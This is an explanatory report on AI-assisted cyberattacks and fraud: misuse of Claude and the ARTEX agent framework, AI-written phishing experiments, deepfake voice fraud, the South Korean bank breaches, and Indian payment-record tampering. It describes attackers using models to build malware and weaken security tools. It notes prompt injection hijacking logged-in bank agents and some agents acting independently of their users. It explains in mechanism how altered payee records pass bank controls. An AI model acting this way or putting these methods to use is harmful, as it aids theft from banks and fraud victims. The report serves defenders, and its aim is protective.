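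Most users wanted help before an attack or with staying hidden during one:

| What the user asked the model to help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware or other attack tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Only 54 of the 832 users had the model help them move through a network, which is what ARTEX's agents do. The figures need not conflict, because the study ended four months before ARTEX came out, and attackers have mostly run ARTEX on DeepSeek, which Anthropic cannot observe.

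The researchers also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential harm. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues read this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work with less effort, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Requests connected with work inside a victim's network became more common. Searching for user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data by 6.2%, while the development of attack tools fell by 12%.

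The 54 users who moved through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. Moving through networks predicted a high score more strongly than any other technique, partly because the scoring method gives it one of the highest risk weights.

A user's technical skill correlated only weakly, at 0.28, with the rest of the score, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a user tried was an equally poor guide. The median user tried 16, and the researchers think that five years ago such a range might have pointed to a well-funded group.

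Banned accounts cannot show how common AI is in attacks, because the study contains no attackers who used another company's model, ran one privately or escaped notice. They are also a poor guide to what attacks achieved. The score rises when someone builds working malware, even if there is no sign that anyone used it, and Guru and colleagues state that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The study also has no comparison group of similar attackers working without a model, so it cannot show whether a user who asked Claude to disguise malware could have done it quickly alone or would never have managed it.

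### Tests against simulated and real networks

Controlled tests remove some of this uncertainty because the researchers know what the agent received and can see whether it reached its goal. The UK AI Security Institute uses simulated networks to test whether models can complete a whole chain of steps, since a model that can break into single machines may still fail to link those break-ins together. On the hardest network, OpenAI's models went abruptly from failing every time to succeeding in every completed run.

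An agent that sends a wide variety of requests and rapidly retries each failure would be easy to detect on a monitored network, though this matters little when no defenders are watching. ARTEX has this weakness because it does nothing to hide its activity by default, according to Greig's *Microsoft* (2026), a news report on Microsoft's November findings. However, its users can change the internet addresses and other identifying details that simple filters check.

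Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, set ten security professionals, six existing AI agents and their own new multi-agent framework, ARTEMIS, to look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Most of the professionals did better than the existing agents. ARTEMIS found nine genuine weaknesses, and 82% of its reports were valid. However, it reported more nonexistent weaknesses than the professionals did, and it had trouble with programs operated by clicking on a screen.

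The gap between ARTEMIS and the other agents supports Guru and colleagues' view that the software built around a model matters a great deal. Both teams stand to gain from this conclusion, since one built ARTEMIS and the other sells the model. The models in Lin and colleagues' test are also now old, and the institute's results suggest that newer ones need less help. The test covered only part of an intrusion. The agents looked for weaknesses at a university that had agreed to be tested, and they did not have to stay hidden for weeks or get out with stolen data while somebody tried to stop them.

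### How much AI adds

Microsoft says AI mainly adds speed. Its researchers wrote in the November post that Greig quotes that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques" and relies on common penetration testing tools. Sophos similarly found that STAC6994's malware-writing agents saved time but worked from published research.

CrowdStrike's 2026 Global Threat Report put the rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI at 89% in a year, but this figure cannot measure how many attacks AI has caused. It counts attacks by groups that CrowdStrike knows to be using AI, whatever part AI played in each attack. If a group uses a chatbot to improve its phishing emails, the count may also include its break-ins with stolen passwords, which needed no AI. The total can also grow without anyone attacking more often. If a group carries out 50 attacks every year and CrowdStrike learns in the second year that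 it has started using a chatbot, the count rises by 50 unless CrowdStrike compares the same groups in both years.

A newer CrowdStrike figure comes closer. Kapko reports that the company saw about 45 attacks by adversaries using AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month was over. The count nearly tripled, but it covers only two months, when ARTEX was spreading and investigators had just learned what to look for. It is also unclear what CrowdStrike counts as one attack. Vapor Panda alone targeted more than 200 organisations in October, so 126 cannot be the number of organisations that agents attacked.

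Meyers agrees with Microsoft about the techniques. He told Kapko that the attacks show nothing new but come at "a speed and scale that we're unaccustomed to". The disagreement is over how much difference speed makes.

One ransomware case suggests that AI agents can make an intrusion much faster. The incident response team at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, investigated an attacker who used a set of AI agents for everything from reconnaissance to extortion and finished in under ten hours. A human crew would typically need about two weeks, according to Business of Tech's *The Intruder Left A Report* (2026). Two weeks is 336 hours, but only about 80 working hours per person, so much of the saving may come from agents running around the clock. The comparison is also between one fast attack and a typical one, and this victim may have been easier to break into than most.

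Vapor Panda offers better evidence of scale, because its list of targets grew when it adopted ARTEX. This may be because each attack now takes less effort. A small think tank, unlike a foreign ministry, may not be worth weeks of a spy's time, but it may become worth attacking once an attempt takes almost no effort. Even if agents fail as often as Storm-0940's did, more attempts can still mean more victims, and old techniques can still harm organisations that were previously too unimportant to attack.

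It is harder to judge whether AI also lets beginners do what only experts could do before. The FBI believes it does, and wrote in its November alert that ARTEX enables people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against many targets at once. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a notice issued on 5 December, describes ARTEX as one example of a wider move to largely automated attacks. ("Super intelligence" is the bureau's term for AI.) Guru and colleagues' finding about skill also supports the FBI's view. But Vapor Panda had years of experience, a store of stolen keys and an operator who knew what to ask for, and Storm-0940 has been active since 2021. Their results show what AI agents add to the work of professional spies, but not whether beginners could do the same.

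## Phishing, cloned voices and false identities at scale

An attacker who can persuade an employee to hand over a password or send a payment may not need to break in. Phishing messages try to do this by imitating a trusted sender. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person, which used to take a lot of work because somebody had to research the victim first.

A language model can now search for a victim's name, summarise the results and write an email that mentions the victim's project or conference. It writes fluently in most major languages, so clumsy grammar no longer gives a foreign gang away. It can also answer replies, which lets one fraudster keep up many conversations at once. Image generators produce fake invoices, bank statements and identity cards to support the fraudster's story.

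Voice cloning software reduces a short recording to a list of numbers that describe the speaker's voice. A speech generator then reads any text in a voice that fits those numbers. On a live call, fraudsters can convert their own speech into the cloned voice as they talk, or use a language model to generate the words that the cloned voice speaks. Face-swapping software tracks the fraudster's expressions and draws another person's face with the same expressions in each video frame.

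### What a message costs and what it earns

> expected gain = chance of success × value of a success − cost of the message

Suppose one in 200 tailored phishing messages succeeds and each success earns the attacker 1,000, for an expected return of 5 per message. If a person writes the messages and each costs 10 in labour, the attacker loses 5 per message. If AI writes them for 0.05 each in computing, the attacker gains 4.95 per message. The break-even success rate is one in 100 for messages written by a person and one in 20,000 for those written by AI.

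AI mainly changes the cost. It may also change the chance of success, but it has much less effect on the value of a success, which depends on getting the money out before a bank freezes it. Fraudsters usually move stolen money through mules, people who lend or sell the use of their bank accounts. If banks freeze half the payments and mules keep half of the rest, a success yields only 250 on average and the expected return falls to 1.25, which still leaves a profit of 1.20 on an AI-written message.

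However, the supply of mule accounts limits the number of thefts. A gang that can launder 20 payments a month needs about 4,000 messages to get that many, and it would earn nothing extra by sending a million more.

### Phishing experiments

The best-known early test is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), which divided 101 people into four groups. In the control group, which received arbitrary phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by a fully automated AI tool, and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), adds that the tool's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases.

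The groups averaged 25 people, so chance alone could move a rate of 54% by almost 20 points in either direction. The experiment is good evidence that tailored emails beat untailored ones, but weak evidence that AI matches experts.

A much larger experiment found a wide gap between the two. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. Their software searched the web for each email address and read the first five results. Small open models then wrote a profile of the person, chose a plausible sender, such as a conference organiser, and wrote the email. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing each.

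| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the AI-tailored emails because it divides by the number sent.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by AI "almost triples" the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because only employees with information about them online could receive a tailored email, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, with click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, or about 6% on average. Compared with that average, tailoring less than doubled the click rate.

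More information about the victim did not help the attacker. Among the third of employees with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on a tailored email, compared with more than 12% of the others. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and strayed from the subject, so the emails contained fewer recognisable details. People with a large public presence may also be warier.

The AI emails cost less than $0.03 each, while each handwritten email cost $7 if the researcher's time is worth $60 an hour. Each click therefore cost about $29 with handwritten emails and $0.29 with AI emails. In the invented example, the attacker would still gain an average of 1.95 per message even if the AI's lower click rate cut the chance of success from one in 200 to one in 500.

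A real attack might get higher click rates than these. The university had warned its staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. The researchers had exempted their emails from the spam filter, but this made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a separate test.

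Click rates from different experiments are hard to compare, because they depend on the workplace and on the story in the email. Czybik and colleagues cite a study of more than 36,000 people in which click rates for unpersonalised AI-written emails exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation did as well as emails written by communications professionals. The paper also notes that a click is often not enough to compromise a system.

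Two other recent studies provide less evidence about real behaviour. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious they found AI-written and real phishing emails, because testing the emails on their intended targets raised ethical concerns. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants knew that the messages were simulated and said whether they would open the link.

### Arup and the fake lawyers

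In early 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected phishing, but was reassured by a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers worth about $25 million to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

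An Arup employee tried to verify a request through a video call, but fraudsters had set up the call. Hong Kong police said that everyone else on it was fake and that the fraudsters had probably prepared the footage in advance from public recordings. Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

US prosecutors describe a similar trick in a case they made public in November 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), three people arrested in Spain and the UK took part in the fraud, which prosecutors value at $129 million. Extradition requests are pending, so no court has tested the evidence, including the allegation that AI was used.

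*Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes how the scheme allegedly worked. A fake chief executive asked an employee in the accounts department for help with a confidential deal and told them to contact a lawyer at a large international firm. The lawyer, also fake, gave the payment instructions. AI may have supplied the voices and faces, but a person still did much of the persuading. One defendant kept a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call", meant to stop victims from discussing the matter with colleagues.

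The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies in just over a year and a half. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* lists hospital systems, a bank in Rhode Island and a pet food company among the victims. One suspect boasted of having laundered $400 million, according to Edelson (2026) in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*.

### Impersonating officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that someone was impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. The sender built up trust and then tried to get into the recipient's personal accounts, according to the summary in Avatier's *Deepfake voice*. A hijacked account would contain more officials' contact details, and messages sent from it would look genuine.

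The following month, an impostor posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal. A State Department cable, which The Washington Post reported in July, described the voice and writing style as AI-generated but did not identify the impostor. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. The impostor didn't have to break into a government system, because anyone could choose Rubio's name for a Signal account.

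Fraudsters have since used officials' identities to steal money directly. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) reports that a fake prime minister of Singapore joined a Zoom call and helped take $3.8 million from one victim. In October 2026 the FBI warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices before the US midterm elections to get money and voter data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*).

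Such attempts now seem common. In a survey by the research company Gartner, 41% of chief information security officers reported deepfake attacks in the past year (Kobie, 2026, *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*). The figure does not show how many attacks succeeded, and it excludes fakes that nobody noticed or suspected.

### False identities at account opening

A bank that opens accounts online usually asks for a photo of an identity document and a selfie or short video. Software checks the document, compares the two faces and looks for signs of a live person, for example by asking the applicant to turn their head. A fraudster can forge the document and hold a fake face up to the camera. They can also replace the camera's picture with synthetic video fed straight into the software, so a check for the edges of a screen or mask finds nothing.

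The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) warned in November 2024 that criminals were using generative AI to alter or create identity documents. They had opened accounts by combining these documents with stolen or invented personal details, and used some of the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds. AI can ease the shortage of mule accounts in this way.

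Published failure rates for face and voice checks are old and come from few systems. Sensity reported in 2022 that deepfakes had fooled the live-face checks of nine out of ten vendors, but the company sells deepfake detection. *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) tested systems that recognise customers by voice. The attack removed the traces that distinguish cloned speech from a live voice, and it beat some systems up to 99% of the time within six attempts. It beat Amazon's commercial service 10% of the time with one four-second attempt, and more than 40% of the time in under 30 seconds.

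As with prompt injection, even a low failure rate matters when attackers can keep trying for almost no money. The bank therefore has to make repeated attempts harder, for example by linking applications that come from the same device.

Employers also encounter false identities in video interviews. Frank on Fraud's *A Deepfake Exit Interview Unraveled Massive Insider Fraud* describes a case in which managers at Telekom Malaysia allegedly recruited an impostor to pose as an employee who had left almost five years earlier. Prosecutors allege that when the personnel department asked for a video call, the managers put the former employee's face over the impostor's. The call helped to expose an alleged fraud of $20 million.

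### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first edition to count AI-related complaints separately. It records 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025 and losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of those complaints (2.2%) as related to AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. This helps explain why the average AI-related loss, about $40,000, was nearly twice the average for all complaints. But the FBI linked only about 7% of investment scam losses to AI.

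The FBI said the AI figures could be too low, iTnews reports. A victim can't tell from a fluent email whether a person or an AI wrote it. The figures could also be too high, since a victim may blame AI for a voice that a human mimic could have produced. Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who sent 95,990 rupees to a caller who sounded exactly like an acquaintance. Seth presents this as voice cloning but gives no technical evidence.

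The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated the US cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's because the group scaled up the FBI's data to allow for unreported crime, so they provide no independent evidence about AI's share.

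In the UK, losses from payments that fraudsters tricked people into making rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025. Losses from payments the customer had not authorised, mostly card fraud, fell 5% to £703.4 million. These figures are from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banks' trade body, as summarised by Payment Expert (2026). UK Finance believes AI has created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. AI may well have contributed to the 19% rise, but it is not clear from these figures by how much. UK Finance also blames technology and telecoms companies, on whose services most of these scams begin, and has an interest in making them share the cost.

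### Why a call back works better than detection

People are bad at spotting fakes. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, which was not reliably better than guessing. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners judged a cloned voice and the real speaker's voice to be the same person about 80% of the time.

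Detection software often works well on the kinds of fakes it was designed to catch and much worse on others. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Detection of phishing text also varies widely. In the 2024 phishing experiment, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised well over 90% of malicious emails with few false alarms, whereas the German university's filter missed almost all of those it was tested on.

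An employee can verify an executive's request without judging whether the voice or face is real, by ending the conversation and calling the executive on a number already in the company's records. Even a perfect clone doesn't help the fraudster, because the call goes to the real executive's phone. The fraudster would also have to take over that phone line or alter the company's records. Criminals sometimes hijack phone numbers, but the FBI received only 971 complaints about this in 2025, compared with 24,768 about business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as executives or suppliers to redirect payments.

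The phone number for a verification call must not come from the person making the request. In the $129 million case, an employee who rang the "lawyer" was ringing the fraudsters. Staff also need permission to question an urgent order from the chief executive, because fraudsters rely on secrecy and rank to prevent the call. A company can make the call compulsory for any large payment to a new account, so that no employee has to accuse the boss of being an impostor.

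Calling back is much less useful against investment scams, the largest source of AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. The victim often trusts a trading platform or adviser that the fraudsters invented, so there is no real person to call.

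## Attacks on banks and payment systems

Between 30 September and early November 2026, attackers stole personal data from 37 South Korean financial companies, including several major banks. Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a framework that lets AI agents plan and carry out an intrusion, and CrowdStrike read files that the attackers had left exposed on the internet. In India, attackers got payment systems to send out money. The known losses are small compared with those from ordinary fraud, but regulators had already warned that such attacks could threaten the whole financial system.

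### The break-ins in South Korea

*How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) lists five banks that had reported leaks by 7 October. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89. The others were BNK Busan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) gives a figure of 40,000 people affected by the Yegaram leak. Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank detected attempts but confirmed no leak.

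The attackers avoided the core systems that hold accounts and move money. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Lee that they came in through supporting networks, which banks protect less well. Coker reports that they entered one bank through a service that loan brokers use to check the progress of applications, and another through a system that supports employees' work on mobile devices. Shinhan's leak included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits, which is roughly what a loan service would hold, though Coker does not say which bank ran the broker service. Outside brokers need access to such a service, so a bank can't isolate it the way it isolates its core network.

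The count of victims kept rising for five weeks. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) gave an early total on 5 October. Nine days later, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reported an update from the Financial Services Commission (FSC), South Korea's financial regulator. *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (Jun, 2026) counted the firms publicly named by 28 October. The latest total comes from *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (The Korea Times, 2026), and it may not be final.

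| Date | Firms | Data exposed | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October | 7 | more than 67,000 people | attacks described as AI-powered |
| 14 October | 16 | about 100,000 records | suspected attacks by AI agents |
| 28 October | 20 | no total | firms publicly identified |
| 5 November | 37 | more than 470,000 records | data leaks since 30 September |

The last row covers 470,000 records exposed in 40 separate leaks, regardless of how the attackers got in, so the total should not be attributed to AI agents or to a single attacker. The number of customers affected may be smaller, since one customer may appear in several records.

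Accounts also conflict on what data leaked. In November the FSC said no names, national ID numbers or account details usable for illegal transactions had leaked, according to The Korea Times. But Shinhan had already reported that names were exposed, and the mid-October count included resident registration numbers. Perhaps the FSC meant only that no leak contained the combination of details a thief would need to move money.

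One of the later victims, the brokerage Daishin Securities, noticed suspicious access on 17 October to a server used for opening accounts online. It had to go through more than 60,000 signals disguised as legitimate activity before confirming a leak, which affected 38,490 customers. News of the leak came out 11 days after Daishin first became suspicious. Jun does not establish that AI agents produced those signals.

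Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University, told Lee that AI was "highly likely" to have been used in the early attacks, because people would need weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. Speed alone is weak evidence, since several gangs working at once, or one gang with ordinary scripts, could also hit many banks in a week. The files that CrowdStrike found are much stronger evidence of AI use.

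### What the attacker left exposed

CrowdStrike linked the attacks it examined to a single internet address. That address hosted a running copy of ARTEX and an open directory, a folder that anyone who finds it can read. The directory contained instructions in Chinese for Claude Code on how to conduct penetration tests. The instructions included another address, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike considers the attacker's main base. Other open directories at that address held ARTEX's settings and records of past Claude Code sessions.

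Coker reports that the attacker used ARTEX mainly to find weaknesses and break into particular services, and that a DeepSeek model did most of this work. The attacker also asked where hackers usually sell Korean data and requested help finding sales groups on the messaging app Telegram. News reports describe these as questions to Claude, but some of the Claude Code sessions ran on other companies' models, so the questions may not have reached Anthropic's model.

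The attacker is known to have used AI, and the search for buyers is good evidence that the motive was money. The attacker's identity is less certain. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the person speaks Chinese, based on the Chinese prompts and ARTEX's Chinese origin. The prompts are the better evidence, because anyone in the world could download ARTEX at the time. Lim warned against blaming China on the basis of the tool.

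In one session, the user asked for a security researcher's résumé and supplied an age, an education and a town in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thinks these details probably belong to the attacker, so the suspect is a 26-year-old in southern China. But the details could be false, or the user could have been writing the résumé for a friend. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reports that a man who answered a phone number that CrowdStrike published said he knew nothing about the matter. CrowdStrike cannot confirm the link, according to Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026), and it titled its own post *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

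CrowdStrike has not tied the attacker to any government. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case. Investigators of the later attacks also found North Korean internet addresses, but the authorities cautioned that these alone do not establish who was responsible, because attackers routinely work through other people's machines.

### How Indian payment systems paid the wrong people

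The South Korean attackers mostly took data, but in India attackers took money, without breaking the payment systems. CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, described the method in a November advisory, which The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports in detail. The victims were banks and other financial companies, along with technology providers that support government-linked payments or pay vendors and partners.

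The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre (I4C), a government body that has issued its own warning, describes how such intruders get in. Together, the two accounts suggest this sequence:

1. The attackers enter through unpatched software or a badly configured server that faces the internet.
2. They reach a business application, sometimes one that an outside provider runs for the victim, and leave the payment interface alone.
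3. They alter a business record, or change the recorded relationship that determines who approves what.
4. The victim's normal process reads the altered record and makes the payment.
5. No alert goes off, and nobody independently compares the record with the facts.

I4C and CERT-In may be describing partly different incidents. I4C also mentions fraudulent payments made through programming interfaces, whereas CERT-In stresses that the attackers in its cases did not exploit these interfaces directly.

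Suppose a lender keeps a list of bank account numbers for the 2,000 suppliers it pays. An intruder replaces one supplier's account number with a money mule's. The next invoice is genuine, as are the employee who enters it and the manager who approves it. The table shows how the lender's controls would respond.

| Control | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Login protection | whether the employee is who they claim to be | passes |
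| Payment interface security | whether an authorised system sent a valid request | passes |
| Approval by a manager | whether somebody with the right to approve has agreed | passes |
| Comparison of payments with records | whether the money went to the account on file | passes |
| Call to the supplier | whether the account on file is the supplier's | fails |

A control against stolen credentials may still catch the intruder at step 3, when somebody has to log in to change the list. But that login is to a supplier database, perhaps hours before any money moves, and the people who watch payments for fraud may not watch the database at all. If the attacker instead changes who has the right to approve, requiring a second approver doesn't help, because the attacker controls both approvals. A fraud model may not help either. If it identifies payees by supplier name, the mule's account looks like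 a long-standing customer's, so the attacker doesn't need to evade the model.

Reconciliation fails here too, because the payment and the file both come from the same false entry. The lender would have to compare the list with records the intruder could not reach, such as signed contracts or an older copy of the list kept elsewhere.

Checking changes to the list also takes much less work than checking payments. If 1% of the lender's suppliers change banks in a month, staff have 20 phone calls to make. Even so, CERT-In found that the attackers had exploited gaps in this kind of review.

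### From days to hours

In the financially motivated campaign against Indian companies, CERT-In found that AI agents had cut the time between entry and final impact "from days to a few hours". It also noted that teams of agents worked in parallel for hours to days. Both can be true if the agents spent days probing many targets but needed only hours once they were inside one. CERT-In did not specify which earlier attacks took days, at least in The Hacker News's account, so the size of the change is uncertain.

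If a bank's staff review changed records every morning, an intruder who needs three days to trigger a payout faces three reviews, while one who gets in at eight in the evening and triggers it by midnight faces none. Hiring faster reviewers would help a little, but holding payments to any changed bank account for, say, 24 hours would be more dependable, because the attacker's speed would then make no difference. The drawback is that honest suppliers would be paid a day late after they change banks.

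CERT-In states that the attackers used AI, but The Hacker News' account does not include the evidence for this. The agency did not say who altered the records or how much was lost in total. I4C put the unauthorised transactions at several crore rupees (one crore is 10 million). In a separate warning earlier in November, CERT-In said a group called Crafty Falcon had used ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and two similar frameworks in a wave of attacks on financial firms.

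Agents speed up the intrusion. Altering a supplier's account number already took one person only a few seconds, and embezzlers did it long before language models existed. AI may now let a gang break into more companies and understand an unfamiliar payment process sooner after entry.

### A group based in Cambodia

The South Korean attacker may have been one person, but Storm-3358, which Microsoft described on 6 November, is a group in Cambodia that attacks banks and other companies in Southeast Asia and elsewhere for money. Jones (2026) reports in *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector* that it began in October and combines ARTEX with conventional tools. Faisal's report on Microsoft's later findings counted the group among those linked to China. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jones, who says only where the group is based.

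Jones also says the group gets in by exploiting servers that accept uploaded files from anyone, and servers that an outsider can trick into sending requests on the outsider's behalf. These requests seem to come from inside the company, so other machines may answer them. The group then installs remote-control software. These flaws are well known, and Jones doesn't name a victim or mention a stolen sum. Microsoft states the use of ARTEX as fact, but it remains unclear how much the agents did and how much the conventional tools did.

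### Customers' own agents at US banks

On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an exclusive for Axios, that large US banks were finding unauthorised AI agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given an assistant the username and password and asked it to do something. The access was unauthorised only in the sense that most banks require customers to log in themselves.

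Some banks have also tracked AI agents that phoned call centres or seemed to act independently of what the user wanted. The evidence that AI agents are present comes from unnamed people at the banks who spoke to Mills, a journalist. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson, however, said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" accessing its platforms. Mills reports no theft, and there is no evidence so far of malicious use.

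These agents are still a security problem because they make thieves harder to spot. A bank could once treat a login by software as suspicious. If 50,000 customers a day now sent agents to check their accounts, and thieves' agents got into ten accounts, only about one in 5,000 automated logins would be a thief's. One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell agents apart and to know whether the customer authorised a given agent.

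A prompt injection can also make a legitimate agent do harm while it is logged in to a customer's bank account, because the customer's password lets the agent do anything the customer can.

Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, as they have done for years with budgeting apps. An agent with read-only access can see a balance but cannot move money. This limits the damage if the agent is hijacked, though it could still leak the customer's finances. Read-only access also does little for customers who want an agent to pay their bills, and Mills found that bankers expect many customers to want this.

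### How one breach could spread

Regulators worry about attacks that stop many banks from working at once, whereas a bank can usually absorb the cost of losing a supplier's payment or a list of customers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, notes in a bulletin on frontier AI that banks and payment systems are among the most heavily attacked and most densely connected parts of the economy. They rely on long chains of suppliers and on shared software.

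When banks share a supplier, their outages coincide but do not necessarily become more common. If 20 banks each run their own payment software, and each has a 1% chance of losing a day to an attack in a given year, they lose an average of one bank-day every five years, and two banks will almost never fail on the same day. If all 20 use one supplier with the same 1% chance, the average is unchanged, but all 20 lose the same day, on average once a century. A specialist supplier may well be more secure than a typical bank, so each bank can be right to choose it even though the country becomes more exposed to many banks failing at once.

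Shared AI models create the same problem. If many banks buy one vendor's fraud model, a trick that works against one bank works against the rest. If their security teams all use one company's model to sort alerts, an outage at that company disrupts alert sorting at every bank at once.

Attackers with AI agents may not need a common supplier to make many banks fail together. In the example above, the banks with separate software were safe from this because their bad days were independent. That assumption is weaker if one person can aim the same agents at dozens of banks in a week. Meyers, of CrowdStrike, made a similar point about South Korea, where he said AI had let one person target many victims in a very short time.

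An attack on one bank can leave other banks short of money. Suppose bank A owes B 100 today, B owes C 90 and C owes D 80. B holds 30 in reserve and C holds 20, and both rely on incoming payments to cover the rest. If an attack stops A from paying, B can send C only 30 of the 90 it owes. C then has 50, so it can send D only 50 of the 80. In total, 190 goes unpaid, although the attack directly blocked only 100. A central bank can lend B and C the shortfall for a day, which is why ordinary outages rarely cause such a chain of missed payments. Lending becomes much harder if A is down for a week, or if nobody can tell whether A's records are accurate.

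The effect of an attack on depositors' confidence is the hardest to predict. Depositors who cannot reach their money, or who hear that a bank like theirs has lost its records, may withdraw what they can, even from healthy banks. These withdrawals may cause a bank to fail even if it could have survived the attack itself.

Estimates of how likely these attacks are still depend on judgement. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a July report by the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, says that data on real-world use are limited. It also says the evidence consistently shows that frontier models can find large numbers of software flaws, many of them serious. The Bank of England also issued a report on the risks of AI models to financial institutions, according to PYMNTS's *Banking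 Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). But an attacker would need to take many steps to get from a flaw in a bank's software to stopping payments across a country, and no attack has yet gone through all of them.

### What supervisors ask of banks

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August, he called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey told banks and technology companies to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms or at a supplier they share. FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber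 threats* reports that he also asked governments to strengthen resilience before the technology outpaces existing safeguards, though the board cannot compel companies or governments to act.

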